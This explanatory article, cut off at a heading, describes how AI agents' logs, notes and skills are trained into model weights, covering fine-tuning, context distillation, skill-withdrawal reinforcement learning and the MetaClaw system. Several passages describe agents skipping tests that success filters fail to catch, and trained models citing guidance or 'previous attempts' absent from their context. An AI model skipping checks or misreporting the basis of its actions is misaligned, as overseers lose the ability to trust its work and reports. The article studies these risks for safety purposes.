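# Training AI models on their own agents' memories and logs

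## What does it mean to recycle an agent's memories and logs as training data?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. If asked to fix a bug, for example, the model writes some reasoning and a command, ordinary software runs the command and returns the output, and the model continues from there until the job is done. Each run leaves a log of the steps, and sometimes notes for next time or a small working script that the agent can reuse. The agent may look things up in these records later. Developers also increasingly train on the records, so that the next model can apply what they contain without having to look it up.

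### Weights and context

A language model's weights and context determine what it does at a given moment. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. The context is the text the model receives while it works, including the user's request, the developer's instructions, the files it has opened, and the output of its commands so far. The weights affect every task, but a piece of context has an effect only while it remains in the text the model receives.

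Developers have usually kept a model's learning separate from its use. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the ordinary arrangement, in which a model stays fixed until its next update and learns nothing from its users in between. An agent built this way starts from scratch every time. Anthropic notes in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code that each session begins with a fresh context. *SoK*, a survey of agents' reusable skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a coding agent that has debugged the same kind of crash a hundred times and still approaches the next one as if it were new. Developers usually address this problem by storing records.

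### Three kinds of record

The fullest record is the trajectory, the step-by-step log of one task. For coding agents, *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) defines it as a sequence of triples, each with a thought, an action and a result. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write the general case as

$$\tau = (s_0, o_0, a_0, s_1, o_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$$

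where $s_t$ is the state of the environment at step $t$ (for a coding agent, the files on disk), $o_t$ is what the agent observes of it, and $a_t$ is the action it takes. The documentation of Harbor, a software framework for agents, has about the smallest example possible. A user asks for a file called hello.txt with a greeting in it. The log holds that request, the model's reasoning (the user wants a simple text file, and the file-writing tool will do), the call to the tool with the file's name and content, and a slot for what came back. A bug fix produces the same pattern many times over.

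Notes are shorter and more selective than logs. When a user tells Claude Code that a project's tests need a local copy of the database program Redis, or that it should install packages with pnpm instead of npm, the agent saves a line in a plain text file that later sessions can load. According to Anthropic, it saves things like corrections, the user's preferences, deadlines, and where to find information outside the project, and skips whatever it could work out from the code. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period, but the notes stay until the user or the agent removes them. Claude Code keeps these notes on one machine, but when many copies of an agent share notes, one bad line reaches every copy.

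A skill library stores procedures. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder with a file of instructions and, if useful, some scripts. For example, Anthropic's skill for PDF forms contains directions for filling them in and a short Python program that lists a form's fields. An agent can run the program without loading it or the PDF into its context. At the start of a session, only the name and description of each skill enter the context, and the agent opens the rest when a task needs it. Jiang and colleagues define a skill formally as a tuple $S = (C, \pi, T, R)$, where $C$ is a condition for when it applies, $\pi$ is the procedure, $T$ is a test for when to stop, and $R$ is an interface through which an agent or another program can call it. A note about Redis has none of these parts and only states a fact for the agent to act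 on.

People can also write skills and notes, but the ones agents write matter most here, because a model's own output then becomes its later input.

### Once round the loop

Suppose an agent works on a company's code for a month with the pnpm note in its context. Its software saves a trajectory for every task, and the agent writes notes and perhaps a skill or two.

A person or program then decides what to keep. This sorting can begin as soon as a run ends. For example, the open-source Hermes agent from Nous Research writes completed conversations to one file and failed or interrupted ones to another. The agent or a second model also goes through the notes, merging duplicates, resolving contradictions and dropping what looks useless. Rewriting many records into fewer, more general ones in this way is called consolidation, and it changes the text but not the model's weights.

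Next the developer trains a model on the selected records, by methods that run from plain imitation to learning from rewards. The model from which this training starts is the base model. The updated model replaces the old one, goes to work, and writes the next month's records. One such round is a generation. In shorthand, with $\theta_g$ for the weights of generation $g$, $M_g$ for its stored text and $D_g$ for the records it produces while working with both:

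$$\theta_{g+1} = \text{Train}\big(\theta_{\text{base}},\ \text{Select}(D_g)\big)$$

The pnpm note can influence $\theta_{g+1}$ in two ways. The developer can train on the text of the note, or discard it and train only on the trajectories, in which the agent typed pnpm several hundred times because the note was in its context. If the new model then uses pnpm without any note, the habit has moved into the weights, which is called internalization. The second way is easy to overlook because nothing in the training data has to look like an instruction.

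Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose much the same loop as a design for future agents. Their system has two modes. In one, it interacts with the outside world, retrieves stored experience and saves more. In the other, which runs rarely and without outside input, it replays what it has stored and trains the useful part into the core model. The stored text shrinks as this happens, partly to free up room. This is sensible engineering, but it also makes it harder to trace later where a habit came from.

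### The agent as a pair

The loop is easier to follow if "the agent" means more than the model. Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, in *Continual Learning in Token Space* (December 2025), defines an agent as a pair: weights plus context. Two copies of one model with different text in front of them can behave as different agents. Hu and colleagues have a similar formula. Slightly adapted, it reads

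$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, m_t, Q)$$

Here $Q$ is the task, $o_t$ is the current observation, and $m_t$ is what the agent has retrieved from its stored text. Both $\theta$ and $m_t$ shape the action, and an observer who sees only the action cannot tell which was responsible.

An agent's memory and its weights change at very different speeds. A note affects the next session, but new weights take data, a training run and tests. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe memory features as already in wide use and changes to weights after release as still under research. The gap is narrowing, though. The coding company Cursor has updated a model from live use as often as every five hours, according to *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* by Subramani, Arike and colleagues.

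Notes are also easier to read than weights. Anyone can open a file of notes, but to find out what a training run did to the weights, a developer has to test the model, and the tests may miss the behaviour that changed. Still, notes show what the agent was told, which is only a rough guide to what it will do. Anthropic warns that Claude Code treats its instruction files as context, with no guarantee of strict compliance, and that when two instructions conflict the model may follow either.

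A user can delete one line from a memory file and keep the rest, or restore last week's version. Once a model has been trained on the file, its weights contain no separate line to delete.

### The first systems

Researchers built the two halves of the loop separately in 2023. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built the text half in *Reflexion*. After a failed attempt, their agent wrote a short account of what had gone wrong, and this went into the context for the next try, but the weights never changed. In AlfWorld, a text game of household chores, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks over a series of retries, whereas the same agent without the written lessons stopped improving after six or seven. Its memory held at most three lessons, because more might not have fitted into the context. Shinn and colleagues described the agent's policy as a memory paired with a choice of model parameters,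 two and a half years before Letta's version.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) did the same for skills. Its agent played Minecraft by having GPT-4 write small programs, such as one for crafting a stone shovel. The agent ran each program, revised it using the error messages, and stored it once a second instance of GPT-4 judged that it had worked. For a new task, it retrieved the five stored programs whose descriptions fitted best. In a new world with four unfamiliar tasks, the agent needed 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average with its stored programs, and 26 to 36 without them.

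The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which had failed all twelve of its attempts at those tasks but succeeded in four when given the library's programs. This sort of result appeals to people who favour text memory because it suggests that one agent can use skills learned by another. But twelve attempts are few, and both agents ran on GPT-4, so the experiment did not test whether the skills would still work with a different model.

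The training half came in October 2023, when *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues) fine-tuned smaller models on 500 successful trajectories from GPT-4, which had answered questions with the help of Google search. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a modest amount of data. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GPT-3.5 rose from 31.4 to 39.2 per cent exact answers, and the small open model Llama-2-7B rose from 14.8 to 26.2 per cent.

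In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) covered six kinds of task, including shopping sites, databases and operating systems, and selected runs more strictly. They started with 35,341 task instructions and kept 1,866 trajectories, for most tasks accepting only runs with a perfect score. Rewriting records was part of the method from the start, as they had GPT-4 add reasoning to trajectories that had none. The choice of records affected the resulting model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered set scored 0.65 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.47 for one trained on unfiltered runs.

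In both training studies, a strong model produced the records (nearly all of them, in the case of AgentTuning), and other, mostly weaker models were trained on them. Neither study used the trained models to generate another round of training data. The studies show that a model can learn the behaviour recorded in logs, but they don't show what happens when each model learns from its predecessors' logs over many rounds.

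### Where should experience be kept?

Storing what an agent has learned in its weights can save time and money, because an agent that relies on stored text has to process that text again on every task. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 so that it no longer needed worked examples in its context, the time per question fell from 9.0 to 2.7 seconds. The cost per question fell by only about 15 per cent, because the fine-tuned model was eight times as expensive to run for the same amount of text.

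Limited space is another problem with storing memories as text. Letta, which argues the other side, puts the context limit for leading models at 200,000 to a million tokens (word fragments) and concedes that their reasoning gets worse well before the context is full. Claude Code loads at most the first 200 lines of its index of notes when a session starts. Dorovatas and colleagues add that a store of text must either grow without bound or be compressed until it loses something important, and that a frozen model cannot adapt to fundamental changes in its environment.

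The third reason, which is harder to measure, is that a model may use knowledge more readily when it is in the weights than when it is in the context. Subramani and colleagues think that language models are bad at handling many interrelated facts in their context, and that an insight is most useful when the model can apply it instinctively. They compare this to the way a person first thinks through each motion of a sport and later just plays. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast episode from the investor Sequoia Capital, the founders of the start-up Engram go further and argue for putting a team's knowledge straight into the weights, so that the model knows a company the way an employee of several years would.

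Training a model on new material tends to damage its old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Subramani and colleagues say this is why the leading systems have not widely adopted weight updates after release. It is also often unclear what a model should learn from a given log, since a run that ended well may still contain many bad decisions.

Letta's case for text rests on these difficulties and three advantages: people can read, check and correct what was learned, delete it or roll it back, and carry it over to the next model. Whatever a developer has trained into one model's weights is lost when they switch to another. In *Memory Models* (June 2026), Letta calls models a depreciating asset and memory an appreciating one. Privacy is another argument for text, since mixing many users' experience into shared weights risks leaking one user's data to another. *Panini* (Rajesh,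 Holur and colleagues, 2026) takes the same side, with a base model that stays fixed and a structured store outside it where all the learning happens.

Letta sells software built on text memory, so its concessions about text are more telling than its enthusiasm. In its June essay, Letta admits that notes become generic and lose detail after repeated rewriting, and that they do not consistently change an agent's behaviour across sessions or models. That last point weakens the claim that text is portable, because a file that is easy to move to a new model may not have the same effect there. In both of its essays, Letta also accepts that developers will distil memories into weights for efficiency. Dorovatas and colleagues want to combine the two approaches, with fast learning in text and slow, infrequent updates to the weights.

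Hardly anyone in this dispute expects agents to do without stored text, and even Letta expects some of it to end up in the weights. They still disagree about which copy counts as the original. A developer who keeps the text as the original can correct it and, at some expense, train a fresh model from the corrected version. If the weights hold the only full copy, the developer has no other complete record to correct it against.

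This matters most when agents have learned something nobody wanted. Suppose one agent writes in the shared notes that the slow tests can be skipped for small changes. Other copies read the note and act on it. A later consolidation drops the words "for small changes". This is drift, a gradual change in behaviour that nobody chose. Subramani and colleagues argue in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* that goals and values could spread between copies of a model in the same way, through shared memory, though this is a hypothesis and not a measured result. While the habit exists only in the notes, someone can easily fix it by deleting the line, and the next session will start without it.

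Now suppose the developer trains a new model on that month's trajectories before deleting the line. The trajectories show agents skipping tests and finishing their tasks, so they pass a filter for success, and the new model skips tests even without the note in its context. Deleting the line no longer helps. Entrenchment is drift that persists like this after the notes where it began are gone. Training mixes knowledge and skills together in the weights, as Rajesh and colleagues point out, so the developer has no line to delete there. Going back to last month's weights would remove the test-skipping, along with everything else the model learned that month. No known experiment has followed a single drift from shared notes into weights and through several generations, so the evidence for entrenchment has to come from studies of individual steps.

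## How is an agent's experience written into model weights?

A training run turns a month of records into an updated model, and the same records can teach a model very different things depending on how that run works. Developers mostly use one of three methods. In fine-tuning on selected trajectories, the model learns to imitate logs of good work. In context distillation, it learns to behave as if some text were in its context when the text is absent. In reinforcement learning with withdrawn skills, it practises tasks for a reward, with skills to help it at first and without them by the end. The experiments on these methods test only the step from records to weights, and almost all of them use records that somebody wanted the model to learn from.

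### Fine-tuning on selected trajectories

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. To fine-tune it on a log, a developer goes through the log and adjusts the weights so that each token that actually came next becomes more probable. A bug-fixing log also contains the user's request and pages of output from tools, which the model has to read but never has to write. Training therefore usually counts only the agent's own tokens. The quantity it pushes down, called the loss, is

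$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_t w_t}\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the log, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that token, and $w_t$ is 1 for tokens the agent wrote and 0 for all others. A developer can also set $w_t$ to 0 for anything else that the model should see but not imitate.

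Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, used this switch to avoid training a model to copy mistakes. They started with 10,000 logs of a stronger model working on software bugs, half of them successful, and trained the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on them. Before training, that model fixed 7.0 per cent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports. Training on all the logs raised this to 28.5 per cent, and training on only the successful ones raised it to 30.9 per cent. They got their best result, 32.2 per cent, by keeping all the logs but setting $w_t$ to 0 for the steps in failed runs that another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, had labelled harmful. The model being trained still saw those mistakes in its context, so it could learn how the agent recovered from them.

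Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model rather than from selection. Training on 5,000 failed runs alone, mistakes included, gave a score of 28.5 per cent, averaged over three training runs. The labelling was also rough. Claude caught only 28 per cent of the harmful steps among 444 steps that the researchers had labelled by hand. A filter like this can improve a model's score even though it misses most harmful steps.

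Logs also contain the notes and skills that guided the agent, and developers must decide whether to keep them. If the pnpm note stays at the top of every log, the model can learn to follow the note and has little need to learn the habit itself. Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCore*, tried both options on skills. They had 3.35 million logs from real users, but the agent had loaded a skill and then acted in only 3.2 per cent of them. They selected about 45,000 of these, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the quality of each run and judged how widely useful each skill was. A run passed if it scored at least 4 out of 5 and had no bad ending, repeated error loop or dissatisfied user. When a passing run had used a widely useful skill, the researchers removed the call to the skill, the text it returned and any remarks about using it, but kept the agent's later actions. After further checks, they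 had 10,037 edited logs.

The trained models were tested on 348 tasks. Each test stopped a log just before the agent had loaded a skill and let the model continue for up to three turns without it. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the result with the untrained model's. It preferred the output of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the edited logs in 82.8 per cent of comparisons, but only 58.9 per cent when the same model was trained on logs with the skill text left in. The model trained with the skill text also tried to load a skill in 44.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 2.6 per cent for the one trained on the edited logs. With a 72-billion-parameter model, leaving the text in gave worse results than no training. This evidence is limited because Claude had also helped to choose and edit the training logs, and because the test replayed old tool output instead of running the model's commands.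 But the gap is large, and the two versions of the data differ only in whether they include the skill text.

Training on the edited logs also had an unintended effect. The models largely stopped loading even the skills that hold information no model could know, such as how to call a company's private software. On 228 tasks that called for such a skill, the larger model's loading rate fell from 65.4 to 7.0 per cent. The model had trained on thousands of runs from which the researchers had removed the loading, and it generalised to skills it still needed, although the logs contained no instruction to ignore them. Adding one unedited log for every four edited ones brought the rate back to 65.8 per cent but reduced the improvement on the other tasks.

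### Context distillation

Cutting a skill out of a log and training on the rest is a rough form of context distillation. In the general form, a developer starts with two copies of one model. The teacher receives a task together with some extra text, such as a note. The student receives only the task, and training adjusts it until it responds as the teacher does. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, write the objective as

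$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CD}}(\theta; x, c) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, c)\ \|\ p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the task and $c$ is the extra text. The teacher's weights are $\theta_0$, which stay fixed, and the student's are $\theta$, which training changes. The dot stands for any possible response, so $p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, c)$ is the full set of probabilities that the teacher gives to its possible responses when it sees both the task and the text, and $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the same for the student, which sees only the task. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

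$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The measure compares the teacher's probability $P(y)$ with the student's $Q(y)$ for each response $y$, giving more weight to responses that the teacher often produces. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Suppose the teacher, with the pnpm note in its context, outputs pnpm 95 per cent of the time and npm 5 per cent, while the student outputs pnpm only 10 per cent of the time and npm the rest. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is $0.95\log(0.95/0.10) + 0.05\log(0.05/0.90)$, or about 1.99. If training brings the student up to 90 per cent pnpm, the divergence falls to about 0.02, and most of the note's effect is now in the weights.

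The formula contains no correct answer and no reward. Training moves the student towards whatever the teacher does when given the text, so a note that has drifted can be trained into the weights in the same way as a good one.

Training can't compare the two copies on every possible response, so it uses samples, and what the student learns depends on which copy writes them. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the samples, so the student trains only on situations that the teacher gets into and may not recover from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the samples and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at each token. The student then trains on situations it will meet in use, but the teacher can only respond to what the student does.

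Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared off-policy and on-policy distillation in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*. They chose mathematics problems that the student had failed in all 128 attempts, but on which the teacher did much better with hints drawn from a reference solution. Off-policy distillation improved the student substantially on these problems, while on-policy distillation barely helped. On-policy distillation worked better on problems that the student already solved more than 60 per cent of the time.

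A second experiment, with invented facts such as "Sne's coach is Cour", suggests why. Off-policy training taught answers of every length quickly, while on-policy training taught four-token answers first and 32-token answers last, because the teacher's guidance on the later part of an answer helps little until the student begins to produce the earlier part. Hao and colleagues therefore let the student write the attempt. They then find where it went wrong and have the teacher rewrite only that part. If habits are learned the way these answers are, it should be much easier for on-policy distillation to strengthen a shortcut that a model already takes occasionally than one it has never tried.

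### Experience Distillation

The extra text can be a whole log instead of a short note. Gou and colleagues call the problem of training a student from such a log Experience Distillation, and their method needs no new runs of the task. The more obvious approach is to put the log in the teacher's context, have the teacher attempt the task again, and train the student on the new attempt. That requires a fresh run every time, which takes a lot of time or labor when a run involves a slow experiment or a human reviewer.

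The agent first attempts a task several times, with its earlier attempts in its context, and the software keeps the full record. The researchers then go back to a point in the record and show the teacher what had happened up to there, together with a condensed version of the entire record, including everything that happened later. The teacher reasons at length and chooses an action. Nobody carries this action out. The software notes it down, returns to what the agent really did and what really followed, and repeats the question at the next point. Each question is a branch one step long. Finally, the student trains to produce the teacher's choices without the condensed record. In symbols, the loss is

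$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EPD}}(\theta; \tau^{\text{exp}}) = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{a'_t \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid h_t, \tau^{\text{exp}})}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a'_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

where $\tau^{\text{exp}}$ is the recorded experience, $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $a'_t$ is the action that the teacher picks with the experience in its context, and $\pi_\theta(a'_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the student gives to this action from the history alone. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the teacher's possible choices. Plain fine-tuning on the log has almost the same formula, with the recorded action $a_t$ in place of $a'_t$.

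The researchers packed all the branches from one pass through a record into a single training sequence, so the student also saw the teacher's earlier choices. In a test on the games, this made generating data and training more than ten times faster and left the scores about the same.

The method was tested on 749 software tasks and six text-adventure games. Software records averaged about 60 turns and 82,000 tokens each. Software results are the share of single attempts that succeeded, and game results are average scores out of 100.

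| Condition | 749 software tasks | Six text games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no experience in context | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Untrained, experience in context | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| After Experience Distillation, no experience in context | 51.4% | 43.8 |
| After plain fine-tuning on the same logs, no experience in context | 8.0% | 17.8 |

On the software tasks, distillation kept 64.8 per cent of the gain from having the experience in context, while plain fine-tuning kept 3.8 per cent. On the games, plain fine-tuning made the model slightly worse than before.

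Copying the logs probably did so little because they recorded trial and error. The researchers kept a software record only if the agent had succeeded after at least one rejected attempt, so copying a record meant copying its failures too. The model had also written these logs itself, when it solved about one task in twenty, so many of the recorded actions were ones it would have taken anyway. The useful information came from comparing attempts. In a game called Detective, for example, the agent had walked into a restaurant in earlier attempts and died there. Training on the recorded action makes the model more likely to enter the restaurant. A teacher that has read the whole record chooses the mayor's house instead, and the student learns that choice.

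This also explains an apparent conflict with the result of Slinko and colleagues, whose model gained more than 20 points from copying unfiltered logs. A stronger model had written those logs, so even the failed runs contained much worth imitating. A developer who trains a model on its own logs, as in the loop from notes to weights, is in a situation closer to that of Gou and colleagues.

Some of the 51.4 per cent success rate may reflect memory of particular repairs, because the main test used the same 749 tasks that the experience came from, and every software record ended with an accepted repair of the task in question. On 494 new software tasks, the share of successful attempts almost doubled, from 4.62 to 8.84 per cent, but this gain of about 4 points is small beside the 46 points on the familiar tasks. The gain on new tasks was about the same whether or not the project had appeared in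 the training experience, which suggests that the model carried over a general way of working more than knowledge of particular code.

Gou and colleagues also ran the process as a loop. In each cycle, the model attempted each of six games four times, the researchers distilled the experience into it, and the updated model began the next cycle with the old experience cleared from its context. The average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0 over five cycles. This comes closer to a series of generations than most work on the subject, and it shows that gains can build up through the weights alone. But the games stayed the same in every cycle, and the measure was the game score, which would not have revealed a harmless quirk that grew from cycle to cycle.

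In a repeat of the comparison on two games, with the student writing the samples, on-policy distillation kept only 9.1 and 0.4 per cent of the gain, while the paper's usual method kept 96.7 and 98.4 per cent. This agrees with the result on mathematics problems. After training, the on-policy models also tended to go back and forth between actions. One, for example, alternated between taking a piece of paper and reading it.

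### Reinforcement learning with skills withdrawn

In reinforcement learning, no one has to write down the right action. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. A common version, GRPO, gives attempt $i$ in a group the credit

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $\sigma_r$ is the spread of rewards in the group. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal, and the model has no better attempt to learn from.

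Gou and colleagues illustrate this with a toy game in which the agent presses three coloured buttons and wins only with one secret combination of 18. The untrained model strongly favoured two combinations. When one of these was the secret, the model reached 100 per cent success in eight updates. When the secret was red-red-green, groups of 256 attempts contained no successes, and the model learned nothing. On the software tasks, reinforcement learning with PPO, another common algorithm, reached only 17.7 per cent after about 505 attempts per task.

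Skills can get a model past this point. With advice in its context it sometimes succeeds, and training then has something to reinforce. The risk is that the model comes to depend on the advice. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, deal with this by taking the skills away during training. For AlfWorld, the text game of household chores, they had six skill files, one for each kind of chore, and divided training into three stages with a limit of six files, then three, then none. Every ten training steps, they tested the model on a matching set of tasks for each file $k$, with and without skills, and computed

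$$\Delta_k = \text{Acc}_k^{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_k^{\text{without}}$$

where Acc is the share of tasks the model got right. They dropped the files with no positive $\Delta_k$, ranked the others, and kept the most helpful ones up to the current limit.

The measured helpfulness of the skills rose early on, as the model learned to use them, and then fell back towards zero. By the end of training, a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded on 87.9 per cent of the AlfWorld tasks without skills and 86.3 per cent with them. A comparable model trained without skills reached 78.2 per cent. The result depended on withdrawing the skills during training. When the researchers instead kept the limit at six files throughout and removed the skills only at the end, success fell by 13.3 points.

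However, a $\Delta_k$ near zero can mean either that the model has absorbed the skill or that the task is too hard for it even with the skill's help. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines this ambiguity in public skill collections, where a maintainer might want to retire skills that models no longer need. In tests on four models with one task per skill, a published rule based on the gain removed over half of the skills whose task the model failed both with and without the skill. The paper proposes checking the model's score without the skill, and trusting a high score only if some other model benefits from the skill on that task. A developer who sees no gain from a skill therefore also needs that unaided score before concluding that the skill is in the weights.

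*SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) makes a different criticism of SKILL0. SKILL0 compares results with and without a skill to decide when to remove it, but its training update treats a success that depended on the skill exactly like one that did not. SKILLC runs each task with and without the skill within the same update. While the skill still helps, it adds a bonus to the credit of skill-free attempts and subtracts the same amount from skill-guided ones. This correction shrinks to zero as the gap between them closes. In the paper's comparison with SKILL0, the method raised skill-free success from 85.9 to 90.6 per cent on AlfWorld and from 70.9 to 74.0 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop. It did worse on some chores that SKILL0 had already mastered. For example, success at picking up an object and placing it elsewhere fell from 100 to 88.5 per cent.

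*SkillScaffold* (2026) instead supplies skills mainly on tasks where the model's unaided attempts fail. On tasks where skills had helped, the model's success rate without them rose by 16.6 to 65.0 points later in training, depending on the benchmark. These were training tasks, so ordinary practice may account for part of the rise.

### What a gate on success lets through

SIRI combines reinforcement learning with distillation, and its agent writes its own skills. In *SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model first trains without skills until it succeeds often enough. It then summarises its successful runs into short pieces of advice, each with a condition for when it applies. The system treats each new skill as a candidate. For a group of attempts at one task, $g$, some with skills and some without, it computes

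$$\Delta_g = \bar{R}_g^{\text{skill}} - \bar{R}_g^{\text{base}}$$

where each $\bar{R}$ is the average return, meaning the total reward from an attempt. A running average of these differences decides whether a skill becomes active or goes into retirement.

In the last phase, the model learns to repeat the skill-guided actions without seeing the skill. A gate decides which tokens count:

$$G = \mathbf{1}[z = 1]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\Delta_g > 0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{action}]$$

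Each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A token therefore counts only if the attempt used skills ($z = 1$), the skills raised the average return on that task, and the token belongs to an action rather than the model's reasoning. The system also gives more weight to actions with more credit and ignores those with negative credit. After training, it discards the skills.

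Without skills, the final model succeeded in 81.3 per cent of WebShop tasks, compared with 72.8 per cent for a model trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning alone. On AlfWorld the figures were 93.0 and 90.8 per cent. The last phase raised the model's WebShop success rate without skills from 71.9 to 81.3 per cent. Before that phase, the model had scored 80.5 per cent with its skills.

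This gate is stricter than copying every successful log, because it checks whether the skill made a difference. But it measures only task success. Suppose a skill file combines a good tip on finding bugs with advice to submit small changes without running the slow tests. The tip raises the success rate, so $\Delta_g$ is positive and the gate opens for the whole run. If the reward depends only on whether the final code works, training makes both habits more likely.

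Leaving out the reasoning is a drawback here too. The agent might have reasoned that the tests could wait because the change was small, but the gate passes only the action, so the student isn't trained directly on the reason. It may still learn to put off tests only for small changes if the examples include large changes where the agent did run them. Otherwise, nothing in the training data limits the habit to small changes.

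He and colleagues tested SIRI on chores and shopping, where the return measures most of what people want from the agent. It measures less of what a company wants from an agent working on its code. SkillCore uses a broader filter that also checks for unhappy users and has a model rate the run, but users won't complain about a skipped test if they never learn about it. Some newer systems alternate between updating skills and weights, so whatever passes their filters also affects the skills that the next model writes.

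### What else changes in the weights

Models trained on reasoning that was guided by a skill can refer to that skill even when it is no longer in context. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, had models complete tasks with a skill in context, then removed the skill from the successful runs and fine-tuned the same models on them. This raised success by 3.8 to 8.0 points compared with leaving the skill in the training data. But in 12.2 to 46.0 per cent of test runs, the trained models referred to guidance that was not there, with phrases like "according to the task guidance". The training runs had contained such phrases, and fine-tuning reinforced them. Telling the model beforehand not to mention the skill made the problem worse, partly because some runs then mentioned that instruction.

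Similarly, the Detective player that Gou and colleagues trained ruled out the restaurant by citing "previous multiple attempts", although its context contained none. The claim was true of its training data, but a user who looked for a record of those attempts would not find one.

Liu and colleagues remove most of these references by detecting the sentences that depend on the missing skill and setting their training weight to 0. This cut the share of affected runs by 72.5 to 94.6 per cent without lowering success. The method is also fast. On AlfWorld, one model trained this way reached 85.0 per cent in 1.25 hours, compared with 81.0 per cent in 19.1 hours with SKILL0. Removing the references makes the model's reasoning less misleading, since the skill they mention is not in the context, but it also makes habits harder to trace. The references correctly show that a behaviour came from a skill,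 and without them it can look as if the model came up with the behaviour itself.

Internalized skills are also subject to catastrophic forgetting. In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026) taught a model families of skills one after another. The model scored between 77 and 84 per cent on one family, depending on the training method, but that score fell to zero within six to ten steps of training on the next family. This happened with fine-tuning, GRPO and SKILL0. Gou and colleagues' five cycles did not test for this kind of forgetting, because every cycle used the same games.

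The skill had not disappeared. When the model was failing all 408 requests for the old family, Qiu and colleagues added the exact name of the right skill to each request, and the model got 69.85 per cent completely right. An untrained model given the same names got none right, so the names alone could not explain the recovery. Further training with fine-tuning or GRPO partly removed this hidden ability, and further training with SKILL0 removed it completely. Ordinary tests could similarly miss an unwanted habit that returns when some phrase in the context triggers it.

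Mixing old training examples in with the new ones prevented nearly all of the loss. Scores on earlier families ended, on average, less than two points below the level they had first reached. However, replaying last month's logs to preserve useful skills will also preserve any bad habits recorded in them.

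## What happens when notes and weights keep updating each other?

Some systems update an agent's skill library and its weights together. The library shapes what the agent does, the resulting trajectories train the weights, and the next skills come from the retrained model's trajectories. Developers couple the two because the agent tends to perform better than with either one alone. The coupling would also let a mistaken skill spread from the library into the weights, and from there into later skills.

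### Fast skills and slow weights

In *MetaClaw*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs commands on a computer and connects to more than 20 messaging channels. Their software sits between the agent and its language model, where it can add skills to the context and record every conversation. It updates the skill library within seconds and the model's weights over hours or days.

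For each task, the software retrieves the skills that look most relevant and puts them in the agent's context. The agent does the task, and a judge model scores the work. Runs that reveal a failure go into one pile. When the pile is big enough, another language model reads excerpts from up to six of the failures, along with the names of the existing skills, and writes new skills that would have prevented them. In the paper's notation,

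$$S_{g+1} = S_g \cup \mathcal{E}(S_g, D_g^{\text{sup}})$$

where $S_g$ is version $g$ of the library, $D_g^{\text{sup}}$ is the pile of failed trajectories and $\mathcal{E}$ is the model that writes skills. The symbol $\cup$ means that the new skills join the old ones. The algorithm has no step that takes a skill out. The agent can use a new skill on its next task and keep using it for a long time. In one simulated month of office work, the system learned on day 2 to make a backup copy before changing a file, and this rule rescued a task on day 19.

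Runs without a visible failure go into a separate buffer for training the weights by reinforcement learning. Training starts once the buffer holds enough runs and the user is away, which the software infers from set sleeping hours, 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse input, or a meeting in Google Calendar. The software waits until the user is away because loading new weights pauses the agent for several minutes, according to the project's documentation (aiming-lab, *MetaClaw*, 2026). The retrained model then runs with the current library, and its failures supply the next skills. Users have to switch weight training on.

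### What each part of MetaClaw added

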